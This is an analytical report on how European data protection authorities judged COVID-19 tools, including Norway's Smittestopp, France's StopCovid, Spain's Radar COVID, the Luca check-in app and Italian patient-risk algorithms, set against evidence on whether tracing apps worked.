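The institute had a serious argument for the app. School closures and bans on gatherings also restrict people's rights, so a tool that let a government lift them sooner could leave everyone freer overall. States also have a duty under the Convention to protect people's lives. The institute's impact assessment, as quoted in *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*, relied on this argument but gave it only a couple of sentences. By June, Norway had brought the virus under control and was already reopening, with no measurable help from the app.

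The authority weighed the app's benefit against the continuous tracking of several hundred thousand people. It held that the intrusion happens when the data are collected, however little the controller then does with them. Users therefore bore the full intrusion from the first day, while the benefit was still only planned. They also could not inspect their own data, because the online service for doing so had not worked since the launch and the institute had no manual alternative. The authority counted this as a breach of the right of access and as a further reason to find the app disproportionate.

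The Oslo Law Review study compares the app with *Uzun v Germany*, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted police GPS tracking of a bomb suspect's car. The Court stressed that less intrusive methods had failed and that the tracking was short and limited to the car. Smittestopp tracked people who were not suspected of anything, wherever they carried their phones, under a regulation meant to last seven months, with a possible extension. The comparison is a little unfair because Smittestopp was voluntary, but it shows how much justification the Court expects for continuous location tracking even when there is a specific reason to follow someone.

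### Can anyone prove a tool works before people use it?

The institute said it was too early to judge the app's usefulness, because it needed infected users to calibrate the algorithm and would have them only if many people used the app. No new tracing app could therefore qualify if an authority required proof of benefit before allowing wide use.

The objection holds for an app's effect on an epidemic. The United Kingdom tried a first version of its app on the Isle of Wight, as part of a wider testing and tracing programme. The epidemic there eased markedly, but researchers had no data to separate the app's contribution from that of the rest of the programme. If the effect could not be isolated on an island with a cooperative population, it could not be isolated with 28 Norwegians.

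Testing whether phones detect each other is much easier. The Norwegian expert group recommended doing this with data from volunteers, and said the institute should not have opened the app to people outside the trial municipalities before the validation phase ended. Such a trial would have needed several thousand informed participants but no national campaign.

A reasonable standard would therefore require proof that the technology works before a national launch, and a plan to measure the benefit afterwards that defines what result would count as failure. The institute defined no such result in its risk analysis. It set no minimum uptake for the app to be useful for monitoring, and it concluded that the app would be worthwhile even if far fewer people than the 60% target used it.

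### Can a low infection rate make a lawful tool unlawful?

Stoltenberg complained that the authority had judged the app by a month with few infections. There was no vaccine, no effective treatment and no immunity in the population, and infections were likely to rise again as society reopened. Infections did rise, and Norway's total recorded cases went from 8,631 by mid-June (Chadwick, 2020, *Norway data protection authority temporarily bans use of coronavirus tracking app*) to 50,130 by the end of the year (*The First GAEN-Based COVID-19 Contact Tracing App in Norway*). More than four-fifths of the year's cases came after the institute switched off Smittestopp, and Norway had no tracing app for most of that time.

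The authority's answer follows from the wording of the GDPR, which allows a controller to process only what is necessary. The need therefore has to last as long as the processing does. An assessment from March could not show that the processing was still necessary in June, when the authority estimated that 0.01% of the population was infected and that many municipalities had no cases.

Smittestopp's storage rules strengthen this answer. The server deleted each position within 30 days, and the institute had decided to cut that limit to ten, so a position recorded in June could not have helped trace an infection in October. Preparing for the autumn required a tested algorithm and an app that people kept on their phones, and only the testing needed personal data.

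This is difficult in practice because people tend to delete apps that do nothing. The institute asked users to keep Smittestopp installed so that the app could restart quickly, but it could not know how many would. A regulation could have dealt with the problem in advance by stating the infection level at which collection starts and stops, so that a pause would look like part of the plan rather than a failure.

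The low infection rate was only one of the authority's grounds. The authority said a drastic change in infections might change its assessment, but a second wave would not have made GPS any more necessary for tracing contacts. The institute had to document a greater benefit from the app or change substantial parts of it.

### Two apps that authorities cleared

Eleven days before the Norwegian notice, Italy's data protection authority had let the national app, Immuni, go ahead but listed shortcomings to correct. Italy could not show that Immuni would slow the epidemic either.

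The apps' designs explain much of the difference. Italy's Immuni used the decentralised Apple-Google system, which collects no location data. An authority can accept more doubt about an app's benefit when the app collects so little data about its users. Timing also mattered, because the Italian authority was assessing a plan, while the Norwegian authority had two months of results to assess.

France's StopCovid is a closer comparison, because it also relied on a central server. Unlike Norway's app, however, it used no GPS, and its server received contacts only from users who had tested positive. In its 25 May opinion on the draft decree for the app, the French authority, the CNIL, concluded that the government could lawfully deploy StopCovid. In the same opinion, it asked the government to evaluate the app's usefulness regularly and to make its continued operation depend on the results. The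 CNIL still found faults in the running app soon after the launch.

### The replacement of December 2020

Norway's health ministry ordered a new app in October 2020, and the institute launched it on 21 December, again under the name Smittestopp. It reused code from the Danish app and ran on the Apple-Google system, without GPS. The government had repealed the regulation, and the new app relied on consent.

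In its annual report for 2020, Datatilsynet wrote that the new app seemed to protect privacy much better. It also blamed part of the delay on haste. The government had not consulted anyone on the March regulation, and Datatilsynet thought even a short consultation might have produced a lawful app much sooner. The regulation came into force almost three weeks before the launch, so there had been some time to consult.

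The new app found contacts about as well as the old one. It identified 80% of close contacts in a field test under realistic conditions, which is further evidence that tracing did not need GPS. However, the test and the earlier estimate did not measure exactly the same thing.

Few people used it. The Oslo Law Review study reports just over 1 million downloads by 23 October 2021, fewer than the first app had gained in two months. Of the 210,239 people registered as infected since the launch, 5,664 (2.7%) had used it to notify others. The study describes the result as harmless but probably useless, and suggests that the institute applied data protection by design more strictly than the law required. It also notes that the app was available only in Norwegian and English until late March 2021, although people born abroad had suffered considerably more from the virus.

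These figures do not support the view that privacy-friendly design attracts users by itself. The expert group had expected more people to join if the institute made the app less intrusive. Perhaps more would have joined in April 2020, before months of public argument about surveillance.

### What researchers later measured

The best evidence that tracing apps can work comes from England and Wales, whose app launched on 24 September 2020 and also used the Apple-Google system. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months, when about 16.5 million people used it regularly and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people it warned later reported a positive test, close to the rate for contacts traced by hand.

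The researchers estimated the number of infections prevented in two ways. The first was a model based on the number of warnings, the share of warned people who were infected, and assumptions about how quickly the warnings arrived and how well people quarantined. It gave 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000). The second compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar case numbers before the launch but differed in how many residents used the app. It gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). Since 1,892,000 cases did occur, these estimates imply that the app prevented 13% or 24% of the cases there would have been without it.

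Those are large effects for an app that covered about 8% of contacts, partly because prevention compounds. If an app cuts transmission by 3% in each round of infection, the tenth round is 26% smaller than it would have been. The model depends heavily on such chains of infection. Six per cent of 1.7 million warnings is about 102,000 infected people, so each of them has to account for nearly three averted cases on average.

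The comparison of local authorities was not an experiment, so it could be misleading. Areas with many app users were more rural and better off, and their residents may have been more careful in other ways. The researchers adjusted for this, and a check on case numbers from before the launch suggested that they had removed most of the bias. The model has a different weakness because nobody knew how many people obeyed the warnings. In one British survey, 11% of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, while other surveys found more than 80%. The researchers assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of transmissions.

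A change to the app in late October 2020 provides some further support. Its operators lowered the threshold for a warning, and the number of warnings per infected user rose 2.9-fold. The estimated effect rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. The model is built so that more warnings almost automatically produce a larger estimate, but the comparison of areas also showed a larger effect after the change.

Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) extended the model to the app's whole first year in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. They estimated that tracing averted about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths. Other plausible assumptions gave between 450,000 and 1.4 million averted cases. They could not repeat the comparison of areas because of vaccination and increased travel. Some of the researchers also worked for the agency that ran the app. Their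 data on who received warnings are less open to dispute. People the app had warned were always at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random person over 16 was to test positive, and 26 times as likely in May 2021.

### What the numbers mean for the decisions of 2020

The results from England and Wales make the Italian and French approvals look reasonable, although they do not show that Immuni or StopCovid had similar benefits. An authority that required proof of benefit before approving any app would have blocked the one used in England and Wales, which probably prevented thousands of deaths.

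Wymant and colleagues' results also allow a rough estimate of how many infections Norway's app might have prevented if it had not been banned. They calculated that each additional percentage point of uptake reduced cases by 0.8% in their model and by 2.3% in their comparison of areas. At Norway's 11% uptake, the lower rate gives a reduction of about 9%. Using the highest estimate of 550 infected people in June 2020, the app would have prevented around 50 infections that month while continuously tracking almost 600,000 people. Over the rest of the year, when there were roughly 41,500 cases, the same reduction would have prevented about 3,700.

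Both figures are probably too high. In the middle half of the English and Welsh areas, between 24% and 32% of residents used the app, and by the *p*² rule an app loses much of its effect when uptake is as low as Norway's. The estimate also assumes that warnings worked throughout Norway, which they never did. Even so, the difference between 50 and 3,700 supports the authority's view that the same app can be disproportionate in one season and defensible in another. It also partly supports Stoltenberg's warning. The authority could not have known these numbers, but its notice did not try to weigh the risk of entering the autumn without an app. The institute could have reduced that risk by moving to the Apple-Google system over the summer.

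Authorities face a harder problem because the least intrusive apps leave the least evidence of whether they work. Kendall and colleagues said their analysis was limited because their data were anonymous, aggregated and minimal, and Elmokashfi and colleagues could measure detection so precisely only because Smittestopp had collected so much. The British operators found a workable compromise. Each phone sent a small daily packet of anonymous statistics, and users entered the first half of their postcode when they installed the app. These data were enough to compare areas without recording where anybody went.

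## Checking impact assessments, suppliers and data retention

A proportionality test depends on the tool working as its controller describes. The controller writes that description in an impact assessment before launch, then relies on suppliers to build the tool as described and on deletion rules to limit the damage if something goes wrong. In France and Spain, and at the European Parliament, the tools that launched differed from what users or authorities had read about them. In Germany, police obtained data that a check-in app had collected only for contact tracing.

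### What an impact assessment contains

For a decentralised tracing app, the four elements that Article 35 requires in an impact assessment might cover the following.

| Required element | What it might cover for a tracing app |
|---|---|
| Description of the processing and its purposes | Every data flow, including ones users never see, such as internet addresses in server logs; every supplier; every storage period |
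| Necessity and proportionality | Why the app needs each item of data to warn contacts, and why less would not do |
| Risks to people's rights | Who could learn that a user is infected, how easily, and what that could mean for the user |
| Measures against those risks | Deleting addresses, disguising uploads, and evidence that each measure works |

The controller must also seek advice from its data protection officer, an internal adviser whom almost every public body has to appoint. Where appropriate, it must ask the people affected for their views. It must review the assessment if the risk changes, so an assessment of a trial on one island would need to be reviewed before a national launch.

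The duty to consult the authority before launch applies only if the planned safeguards leave a high risk. For example, an app's uploads might show a telecom operator which of its subscribers are infected. If the developers make every phone send occasional fake uploads that the operator can't distinguish from real ones, the risk falls and the controller may not need to consult the authority. If they can't, the controller must send the authority its impact assessment and wait for an answer. The authority's time limit for answering pauses while it waits for information it has requested. National law can also require the authority's permission for public-health processing, as Italian law did for the Immuni app.

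Liberties' country record shows that governments often failed to assess risks first. In April 2020, Slovenia's data protection authority advised the health ministry to assess the risks before considering a law. In July it pointed out that the government had produced its assessment after the law had passed. Poland's authority complained that the tracing app ProteGo Safe had no assessment. The developers of Lithuania's Karantinas app had not consulted the country's authority, and without an adequate assessment they had little way of knowing whether they needed to.

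An assessment can also leave out parts of a service outside the software. Germany's federal authority considered the Corona-Warn-App's data protection sufficient in June 2020 but objected to its telephone hotline. Infected users whose laboratory could not issue a QR code had to call the hotline to get one, which was less private than using the app under a pseudonym. At Brussels Airport, the assessment covered the cameras but not the medical room.

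### StopCovid after its launch

The French authority, the CNIL, accepted the plans for StopCovid in May 2020 and promised to inspect the app once it was running. The app launched on 2 June and had 1.9 million downloads by 23 June, according to official figures reported by Le Quotidien du Médecin.

Under the approved design, an infected user's phone would send the central server only the contacts who had been within about a metre for at least 15 minutes. Gaëtan Leurent, a cryptographer at Inria, the institute that led the app's development, tested the first version and found that it uploaded every contact from the previous 14 days, including people who had only walked past the user. The news site Mediapart published the finding in mid-June, and the CNIL's inspectors confirmed it. An update in late June made the phone filter contacts before uploading them, but people who had not installed it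 were still using the faulty version.

By 23 June, only 68 users had reported a positive test, although each of their uploads could contain the pseudonyms of many other people. More worryingly, the CNIL had examined the plans, which were sound, and could find this fault only by inspecting the app after release.

The inspectors found three other problems. The ministry had not told users enough about reCAPTCHA, which the app's first version used to distinguish people from bots. This Google service collects information about the device and sends it to Google for analysis. The ministry's contract with Inria lacked some of the terms that Article 28 requires between a controller and a processor. The impact assessment was incomplete. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, it did not fully cover the data kept for security purposes.

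On 20 July the CNIL published a formal notice giving the ministry one month to correct these faults. If the recipient of a formal notice complies by the deadline, the case ends. The CNIL considered the new version largely compliant with the GDPR, but also asked the government to say whether the app was helping against the epidemic.

The CNIL closed the notice on 3 September. In the press release *StopCovid* (2020), the Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé stressed the CNIL's finding that the app had respected the essential privacy requirements. That is accurate, but it describes a list of faults as favourably as the facts allow. The ministry later stated that the CNIL had closed the case because the ministry had met its demands.

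The CNIL kept inspecting France's other COVID-19 systems, including its databases of test results and vaccinations. It reported that by May 2021 it had issued ten opinions on these systems and carried out 32 inspections (CNIL (2021)).

### Radar COVID: an assessment after the pilot

Spain built its Radar COVID app on the Apple-Google system, which was designed to collect little data. The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the economy ministry, led the project and hired the technology company Indra. On 18 February 2022, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) reprimanded SEDIA. The AEPD's *Recurso de reposición Nº RR/00189/2022*, its response to SEDIA's appeal, sets out the facts and much of the reasoning.

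SEDIA tested the app on the island of La Gomera from 29 June to 31 July 2020, using simulated infections. It wanted about 3,000 participants but let anyone download the app, partly because access codes would have been complicated and might have put people off. By the end of the pilot, the app had been downloaded more than 58,000 times. SEDIA completed its first impact assessment on 12 August, twelve days after the pilot ended and one week before the app went into service nationwide.

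SEDIA argued that it had completed the impact assessment early enough, because the pilot had used invented infections and the assessment was ready before the app handled anyone's real health data. The AEPD replied that participants had installed the app on their own phones, so the app had processed their personal data even though the diagnoses were false. The Court of Justice later took the same view of test data in the Karantinas case.

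SEDIA's argument has some force on the level of risk. A false diagnosis reveals nothing about anybody's health, so the pilot arguably did not pose the high risk that makes an impact assessment compulsory. But the specifications for Indra's contract, dated 10 and 12 June, already listed an assessment among the documents to be delivered. SEDIA evidently expected to need one but started the pilot without it.

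The privacy policy was a more obvious failure. The version of 7 August stated that neither the app nor the server stored personal data "of any kind", and that users' rights to see or delete their data therefore did not apply. Five days later, SEDIA wrote in the impact assessment that users might be identifiable, that IP addresses are personal data, and that somebody might be able to map people's relationships or work out who was infected.

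The October version of the policy listed users' rights but still stated that the keys contained no personal data. SEDIA's website repeated in January 2022 that the app collected no personal data. The AEPD called the information confusing, long-winded and contradictory. It also found that the data protection officer's contact details were still missing in February 2022.

The AEPD found no proof that SEDIA had consulted the data protection officer while preparing the assessment. SEDIA said it had asked the officer whether to publish the document, and the officer had advised that such documents should generally stay unpublished. SEDIA published it anyway in September. Advice on whether to publish does not replace the advice on risks that Article 35 requires.

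The AEPD complained that the first version of the assessment examined only compliance with Spain's security standard for public IT systems. This is hard to reconcile with the long passages about identifying users that the AEPD quotes from the version of 12 August. The agency may have meant a separate security analysis by Minsait, an Indra company, which put the highest current risk at 2.6 out of ten. Minsait's recommendations concerned digital signatures and login mechanisms, so its low risk score does not show how easily a neighbour could discover who was infected.

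### Who was instructing whom

SEDIA maintained that it had always been a processor acting for the health ministry, but the first two versions of its own assessment listed one of its departments as a controller. Only the third listed that department as a processor. The first agreement to describe SEDIA as a processor dates from 19 August 2020, the day of the national launch. It did so in one sentence and lacked the terms that Article 28(3) requires.

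The AEPD concluded that SEDIA had been the controller until then, since it had chosen the decentralised Bluetooth design, hired Indra and written the privacy policy. SEDIA said that the ministry had given it instructions at regular meetings and that the state of alarm, Spain's emergency regime, had made formal contracts difficult. The AEPD found no record of any instruction in the minutes, and SEDIA could not produce even an email. The emergency is a weak excuse in any case, because the state of alarm ended on 21 June, eight days before the pilot began, and SEDIA managed to draft a €330,537.52 contract with Indra, which takes more work than drafting a processor's contract.

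### A weakness that developers had judged remote

Radar COVID also had a technical flaw that let anyone able to watch the app's traffic infer who was infected, because only infected users' phones uploaded keys. A telecom operator could do this most easily, since it also knows its subscribers' names. SEDIA's developers knew about the problem but thought an operator was unlikely to exploit it, and they waited for a scheduled update to fix it.

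By the time of the correction on 8 October, users had entered 3,059 codes confirming a positive test, including 574 before SEDIA published the source code on 9 September. About 2,485 people therefore reported a diagnosis during the month when anyone could see from the code how the app behaved.

SEDIA said it knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw, and that stopping the app would have deprived the public of a useful tool. Both points matter when deciding how urgent a repair is. The AEPD answered that correcting a flaw does not undo the infringement, because Article 25 requires a controller to identify and reduce such risks while designing the tool. SEDIA could have defended the delay more easily if it had recorded the risk in an assessment before launch, along with its reasons for accepting the risk and a date for the repair.

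The reprimand covered breaches of the rules on transparency, accountability, data protection by design, contracts with processors and impact assessments. SEDIA appealed on 28 March 2022, and the AEPD responded that it had already considered and rejected essentially the same arguments. The agency had also opened separate proceedings against the health ministry.

### Trackers on the European Parliament's testing website

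In September 2020 the European Parliament opened a website, provided by an outside company, where its members and staff could book COVID-19 tests. On 29 October six members complained to the EDPS with the support of the privacy group noyb, according to *EDPS Issues Decision Confirming EU Parliament’s Cookie Violations* (Pearce and Webber, 2022).

They objected to the site's cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. These came from Google Analytics, which measures visits to a website, and the payment company Stripe. Bloomberg Law's *EU Parliament Told to Fix Illegal Export of Covid Data to U.S* (2022) reports that these trackers stayed on the site from 30 September to 20 November, three weeks after the complaint. The complaint also alleged that the site's cookie banners listed only some of the cookies and were inconsistent with one another (K&L Gates, 2022).

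In July 2020, the Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans' data adequately. After this judgment, known as *Schrems II*, organisations could still use standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission, but they had to ensure essentially equivalent protection for the data in practice. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Parliament relied on such clauses but could not demonstrate that protection.

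On 5 January 2022 the EDPS reprimanded the Parliament for breaching the rules on transparency and transfers in Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions. Inside Privacy reports that the EDPS also gave the Parliament one month to correct the website's privacy notice. The notice therefore still needed correcting more than fourteen months after the complaint.

Bloomberg Law opens its report by saying that lawmakers' test data went to the United States, but the passage it quotes from the decision refers more narrowly to personal data processed through the trackers. A tracker can reveal that a particular browser visited a test-booking page, which is sensitive for a politician, but this does not show that Google received anyone's test result.

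This failure would have been the easiest of those described here to prevent. A browser's developer tools list the cookies a page sets and every outside company it contacts, so a member of the Parliament's staff could have found the trackers in a few minutes before launch. In July 2023 the Commission approved a new framework for data transfers to American companies that sign up to it, so an assessor would now check whether the supplier has done so. Websites must still tell visitors about cookies and obtain their consent.

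### Deletion dates and expiry clauses

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows a controller to keep identifiable data only for as long as its purpose requires. Most tracing apps met this rule by deleting each record after a short period. Radar COVID deleted keys from phones and the server after 14 days. Deleting records this way limits how much data an attacker could steal on any given day, but it does not set an end date for the app itself.

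Some governments wrote an end date into law. Italy's decree required the health ministry to stop using Immuni and delete or anonymise its data by 31 December 2020. The government later moved the date to the end of 2021 and then to the end of 2022. The French decree tied StopCovid to the state of health emergency and allowed it to run for up to six months afterwards. This limit was more flexible but harder for users to predict, because parliament kept extending the emergency. An end date has some value even if the government can postpone it, because the app stops by default and ministers have to act openly to keep it going. In Norway, the authority's warning led the institute to announce the deletion of Smittestopp's data well before the regulation was due to expire.

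Spain left the details of data deletion to later agreements. The Boletín Oficial del Estado (2020), the official gazette, published a deal between the economy and health ministries on 15 October, eight weeks after Radar COVID's national launch. The deal required each agreement with a region to settle who would end the processing and how the parties would delete all the information. The department running the app also had to set deletion periods, including for its logs, and get the health ministry to approve them. The ministries had identified the right questions, but users who installed the app in August had no way to find the answers.

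### Police access to Luca data in Mainz

Short storage periods do not prevent misuse while the data exist. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle generally forbids using data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which the controller collected them. In its 2020 guidelines on tracing apps, the EDPB named law enforcement as a purpose controllers should exclude.

Luca was a privately developed German app that replaced paper guest lists in restaurants and bars. Visitors registered their name, address and telephone number and scanned a QR code at the door. If a guest tested positive, the local health office could ask the venue to release the data of everyone who had been there at the same time. The app encrypted each visit twice, so neither the health office nor the venue could read the contact details without the other.

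On 29 November 2021 a man fell after leaving a restaurant in Mainz and later died. Police looking for witnesses turned to the health office. According to Luca's operator, culture4life, the office simulated an infection at the restaurant, and the venue released its data. The police then contacted 21 guests. The regional broadcaster SWR made the case public in January 2022.

Since November 2020, section 28a of Germany's Infection Protection Act had restricted the use of guest data to contact tracing and required deletion after four weeks. Parliament had good reason to add the restriction, because police in several states had used restaurants' paper lists in investigations that summer. The Mainz public prosecutor's office acknowledged that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis for accessing the data and said it would not use the data further. The data protection authority of Rhineland-Palatinate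 opened an investigation, and culture4life condemned the access.

The encryption worked as designed and kept out hackers and the company itself, but it could not protect the data once both keyholders cooperated, and a false infection was enough to get the venue to cooperate. Someone outside the health office might have discovered the deception sooner by comparing a log of requests with confirmed infections. Collecting less data would have been a stronger protection. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App also let people check in at venues, but it did not record their names, so there was no guest list for the police to request.

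When public contracts for contact tracing ran out in 2022, the company behind Luca turned it into an app for paying restaurant bills. People who had installed Luca to comply with pandemic rules now had a commercial payment app on their phones. A public body that licenses a supplier's product should therefore specify in the contract what happens to user accounts and contact details when it stops using the product.

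### A list of checks

Before launch:

- Compare the date of the impact assessment with the first day on which anyone outside the development team used the tool, including in a pilot. Radar COVID's assessment came six weeks after its pilot began.
- Read the privacy policy alongside the assessment. SEDIA described the same data as impersonal in one and potentially identifying in the other.
- Ask for the data protection officer's written advice on the risks. SEDIA could not prove that it had sought any.
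- Record every outside company that the app or website contacts. This would have revealed the trackers on the Parliament's website.
- Check each supplier's contract against Article 28. The French ministry's contract with Inria had gaps even though the project was under close public scrutiny.

After launch:

- Inspect what the released version actually uploads, and stop old versions from working once a correction is available. StopCovid's first version sent the server contacts that it should have filtered out.
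- Give each known weakness an owner, a written risk rating and a repair date. Radar COVID's developers left a flaw in place while thousands of users reported diagnoses.
- Review transfers abroad whenever the law changes. The Parliament's site went live about two months after *Schrems II*.

At shutdown:

- Name the person who will switch the tool off and delete the data, including logs and suppliers' copies. Spain's ministries had not settled this when Radar COVID launched nationwide.
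- Until deletion is complete, compare every request for data with the event that is supposed to justify it. In Mainz there was no infection.
- Make sure the supplier cannot carry users over to a new service without asking them, a risk that Luca's change of business illustrates.

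## Judging tools that score patients or analyse faces

Tracing and check-in apps mostly stored and compared what phones had recorded, whereas an algorithm that scores patients creates new information about their health. No doctor has made its prediction, and the patient may never hear about it. Face-analysis software can turn an ordinary photograph into measurements that identify the person in it. The AI Act now has specific rules for several of these tools, but during the pandemic data protection authorities had to judge them under the GDPR.

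### Ranking patients in north-eastern Italy

On 15 December 2022 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined three public health authorities in the Friuli Venezia Giulia region. MLex's *Three Italian healthcare providers receive GDPR fines* (2023) names them as Friuli Occidentale, Friuli Centrale and Giuliano Isontina. All three had used algorithms to classify patients by their risk of complications if they caught COVID-19. According to the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2022* (2023), the aim was to identify the most suitable tests and treatment in good time.

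The health authorities used records they already had. For the one case that reached Italy's highest court, the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) mentions the health authority's own databases and the electronic health record. This record collects digital documents about a patient's past and present care, including care outside the national health service.

Neither annual report says which illnesses raised a patient's score or by how much. The tool may have been a fixed table of points. If a table gave two points for being over 80, two for chronic lung disease and one for diabetes, an 83-year-old with diabetes would score three and rank above a 60-year-old with lung disease, who would score two. A trained model's weights would instead come from the records of earlier patients. Van Quathem and Mele, of the law firm Covington & Burling, call the Friuli tool an AI system, while the Garante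 refers only to algorithms in its account of the fines.

It is also uncertain what a high score led to. Van Quathem and Mele write that it set patients' priority on hospital waiting lists, but the Garante's 2022 report does not mention this. This matters because a patient's place on a waiting list can affect them much more than an extra call from a doctor.

The region had asked for the ranking and specified how to carry it out, but the Garante held that the health authorities were still responsible. As controllers of their patients' records, they had to check for themselves whether any law allowed what the region wanted. Brussels Airport had faced much the same problem with a federal protocol. A health authority is in a more awkward position, though, because the region making the request also oversees and funds it.

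### Why ordinary care did not cover the ranking

The health authorities argued that predictive medicine was part of their standard care, which Article 9(2)(h) permits. Its wording partly supports them, since it mentions preventive medicine and the management of health systems. For example, a family doctor who checks the practice's files to see who needs a flu vaccination is practising preventive medicine and does not need to ask for consent first.

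The Garante saw the ranking as a separate activity. It meant automatically analysing a very large number of people to predict how their health would develop, whether or not they were seeking treatment. The Garante considered that this required a specific legal provision. Article 2-sexies of Italy's data protection code allows processing of health data in the substantial public interest only under a rule that specifies the types of data, the permitted operations, the public interest and the safeguards. The health authorities had neither such a rule nor patients' consent.

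An emergency decree of 19 May 2020, which the Garante cited in its decisions, provided for predictive models of the population's health needs but gave that task to the health ministry. The decree counts more heavily against the health authorities because it did not mention them. Parliament's separate authorisation of such models is weaker evidence that they fall outside ordinary care, since the ministry does not treat patients and would have needed a law in any case.

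Garante Privacy (2023) gives a practical reason for the authority's strictness. During the pandemic, the authority wanted to stop local and national bodies from each adopting their own systems for analysing citizens' health data without central coordination, partly because of how public money would be spent. This aim is sensible, but it concerns good administration more than privacy.

Another country might reach a different result, because Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states add their own conditions for health data, and Italy's code sets strict ones. Elsewhere, a general law on preventive care might be enough if it contained the safeguards that Article 9 requires.

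### What patients were not told

The three health authorities did not tell patients about the ranking. Patients who do not know they have a score cannot ask to see it, correct the record behind it or object to it.

They had not carried out an impact assessment either. EU guidelines list criteria that indicate a high risk, and processing that meets two of them usually requires an assessment. The Garante found that the ranking certainly met two, because it used sensitive data and concerned patients, who are vulnerable people. It might also have met the criteria for large-scale processing and innovative use of technology.

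The Garante rejected the emergency as an excuse because the pandemic's urgent decrees had not suspended the duty to assess risks and, in its view, could not have done so. Five weeks earlier, it had penalised another Italian health authority for removing the privacy filters from its patient records between March 2020 and May 2022, believing this would simplify care. The change let staff open the records of people they were not treating, and one patient discovered that a colleague had repeatedly looked at hers.

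The Garante fined each of the three Friuli authorities €55,000. Enforcement Tracker's *Azienda Universitaria Friuli Occidentale* lists the large number of people affected as an aggravating factor. The Garante also ordered all three to erase the data they had obtained from the ranking. The order covered only these results, so doctors kept the medical records they needed for treatment.

In February 2022 the Garante had been more lenient with seven regions and the province of Bolzano. At the health ministry's request, they had run algorithms over the health data of their entire populations and sent the ministry totals by sex and broad age group. The Garante, which attended the ministry's working group as an observer, opened an inquiry into the group's work. It found the same faults, a missing legal basis and no impact assessment, but issued only reprimands because the data were pseudonymised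 and the ministry received only aggregated figures. The Friuli exercise, by contrast, was meant to produce a result for each patient.

### The appeal

One of the decisions went to court in Udine, so the health authority involved was probably Friuli Centrale, which is based there. The court annulled the Garante's decision on 20 November 2023. The Garante appealed, and on 6 March 2025 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, ruled in the Garante's favour.

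The Court of Cassation relied on the rules for the electronic health record. As the Garante summarises the ruling, patients had to consent twice, first to having their data collected in the record and then to having it consulted for their care. Even with both consents, staff could use the record only for a patient they were treating, and only as far as that patient's current care required. The rules allowed software that supports diagnosis and treatment within the same limit, but they did not allow a health authority to process many patients' records together to produce a summary for planning. Planning and research were separate purposes, for which the authority could not use data that identified patients.

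The court's reasoning is narrower than the Garante's because it rests on the terms of one Italian record system. It does not settle whether a hospital could rank patients using only its own files. The court did support the Garante on responsibility, holding that a health authority must use all its powers to protect the data it controls and that regional rules do not excuse it. The 2025 report does not record whether the case went back to Udine or whether the health authority ultimately paid.

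### The medical case for finding vulnerable patients early

In spring 2020 there was no vaccine or proven treatment for COVID-19, but a health service that knew which people were at high risk could warn them and explain how to avoid infection. Milan's public health agency identified 127,292 residents aged 70 or over with illnesses that increased their risk of dying from COVID-19, and gave their names to their family doctors. The doctors were to call them, explain the risks and advise them on precautions, including with relatives, but the programme included no clinical treatment.

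By the end of May 2020 the doctors had called 48,613 of these patients, or 38%. *Reduction of adverse outcome due to COVID-19 infection in a high-risk population* (Russo, Faccini and colleagues, 2023) compared them with the 78,679 who had not been called. The table shows how much higher the rate of each event was among the patients who had not been called, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. A ratio of 2 would mean that their rate was twice that of the patients who had been called.

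| Event | After 3 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 infection | 3.88 | 1.28 |
| Hospital admission with COVID-19 | 2.66 | 1.31 |
| Death from any cause | 2.52 | 1.23 |

These differences are too large to credit to a phone call alone. Russo and colleagues point out that the calls were not randomly assigned and that doctors mostly reached patients they already saw often. Those patients were also more likely to have had flu and pneumonia vaccinations, so they may have been more careful in general. Patients who fell ill or died before their doctor called could also have been counted as uncalled, which would exaggerate the benefit unless the researchers corrected for it.

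The study still gives a health authority a reasonable case for trying the calls. They are cheap, and if they caused even a small part of the measured difference, they would have saved many lives in a group this size. The study does not show that a sophisticated algorithm was necessary, because Milan selected people by age and existing illness, criteria a doctor could apply from a list.

Milan's list raises the same legal question as the Friuli rankings, since a public agency searched medical data for people at risk and sent their names to doctors. If the Garante's reasoning is right, the Milan agency also needed a specific law. Patients who would have welcomed a warning could then have gone without one until the government wrote a decree, which is the strongest reason for discomfort with the Friuli decisions.

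### Lawful ways to reach the same patients

The quickest option was probably to leave the search to family doctors. The region could have published its criteria, and each doctor could have applied them to the practice's own records and called the patients who matched. The doctors already treated these people and owed them professional secrecy, so the care exception would have fitted much better, and nobody would have needed a central list. Recital 91 of the GDPR also suggests that an individual doctor's processing of patient data is not large-scale, which makes a compulsory impact assessment less likely. But doctors' records may lack hospital data, and a busy doctor may never run the search.

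A central ranking of patients needed a law, and Italy could legislate quickly, as the April 2020 decree for the Immuni app showed. A similar decree for patient scoring could have listed the illnesses to consider, limited access to the results to the patient's own doctor, required a notice and set a date for deleting the scores. It would also have had to specify what doctors could do with the scores, so that a score meant to prompt a warning call was not later used to move someone down a waiting list.

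The predictive decree of May 2020 did not provide such a text, leaving the details to a further ministerial decree on which the Garante would give an opinion. The Garante reports that the ministry had still not adopted that further decree by the end of 2025. In the meantime, the ministry may classify chronic illnesses to build its models, as long as patients are not directly identifiable. This may help it estimate how many hospital beds a region needs, but doctors cannot use it to decide which patients to call.

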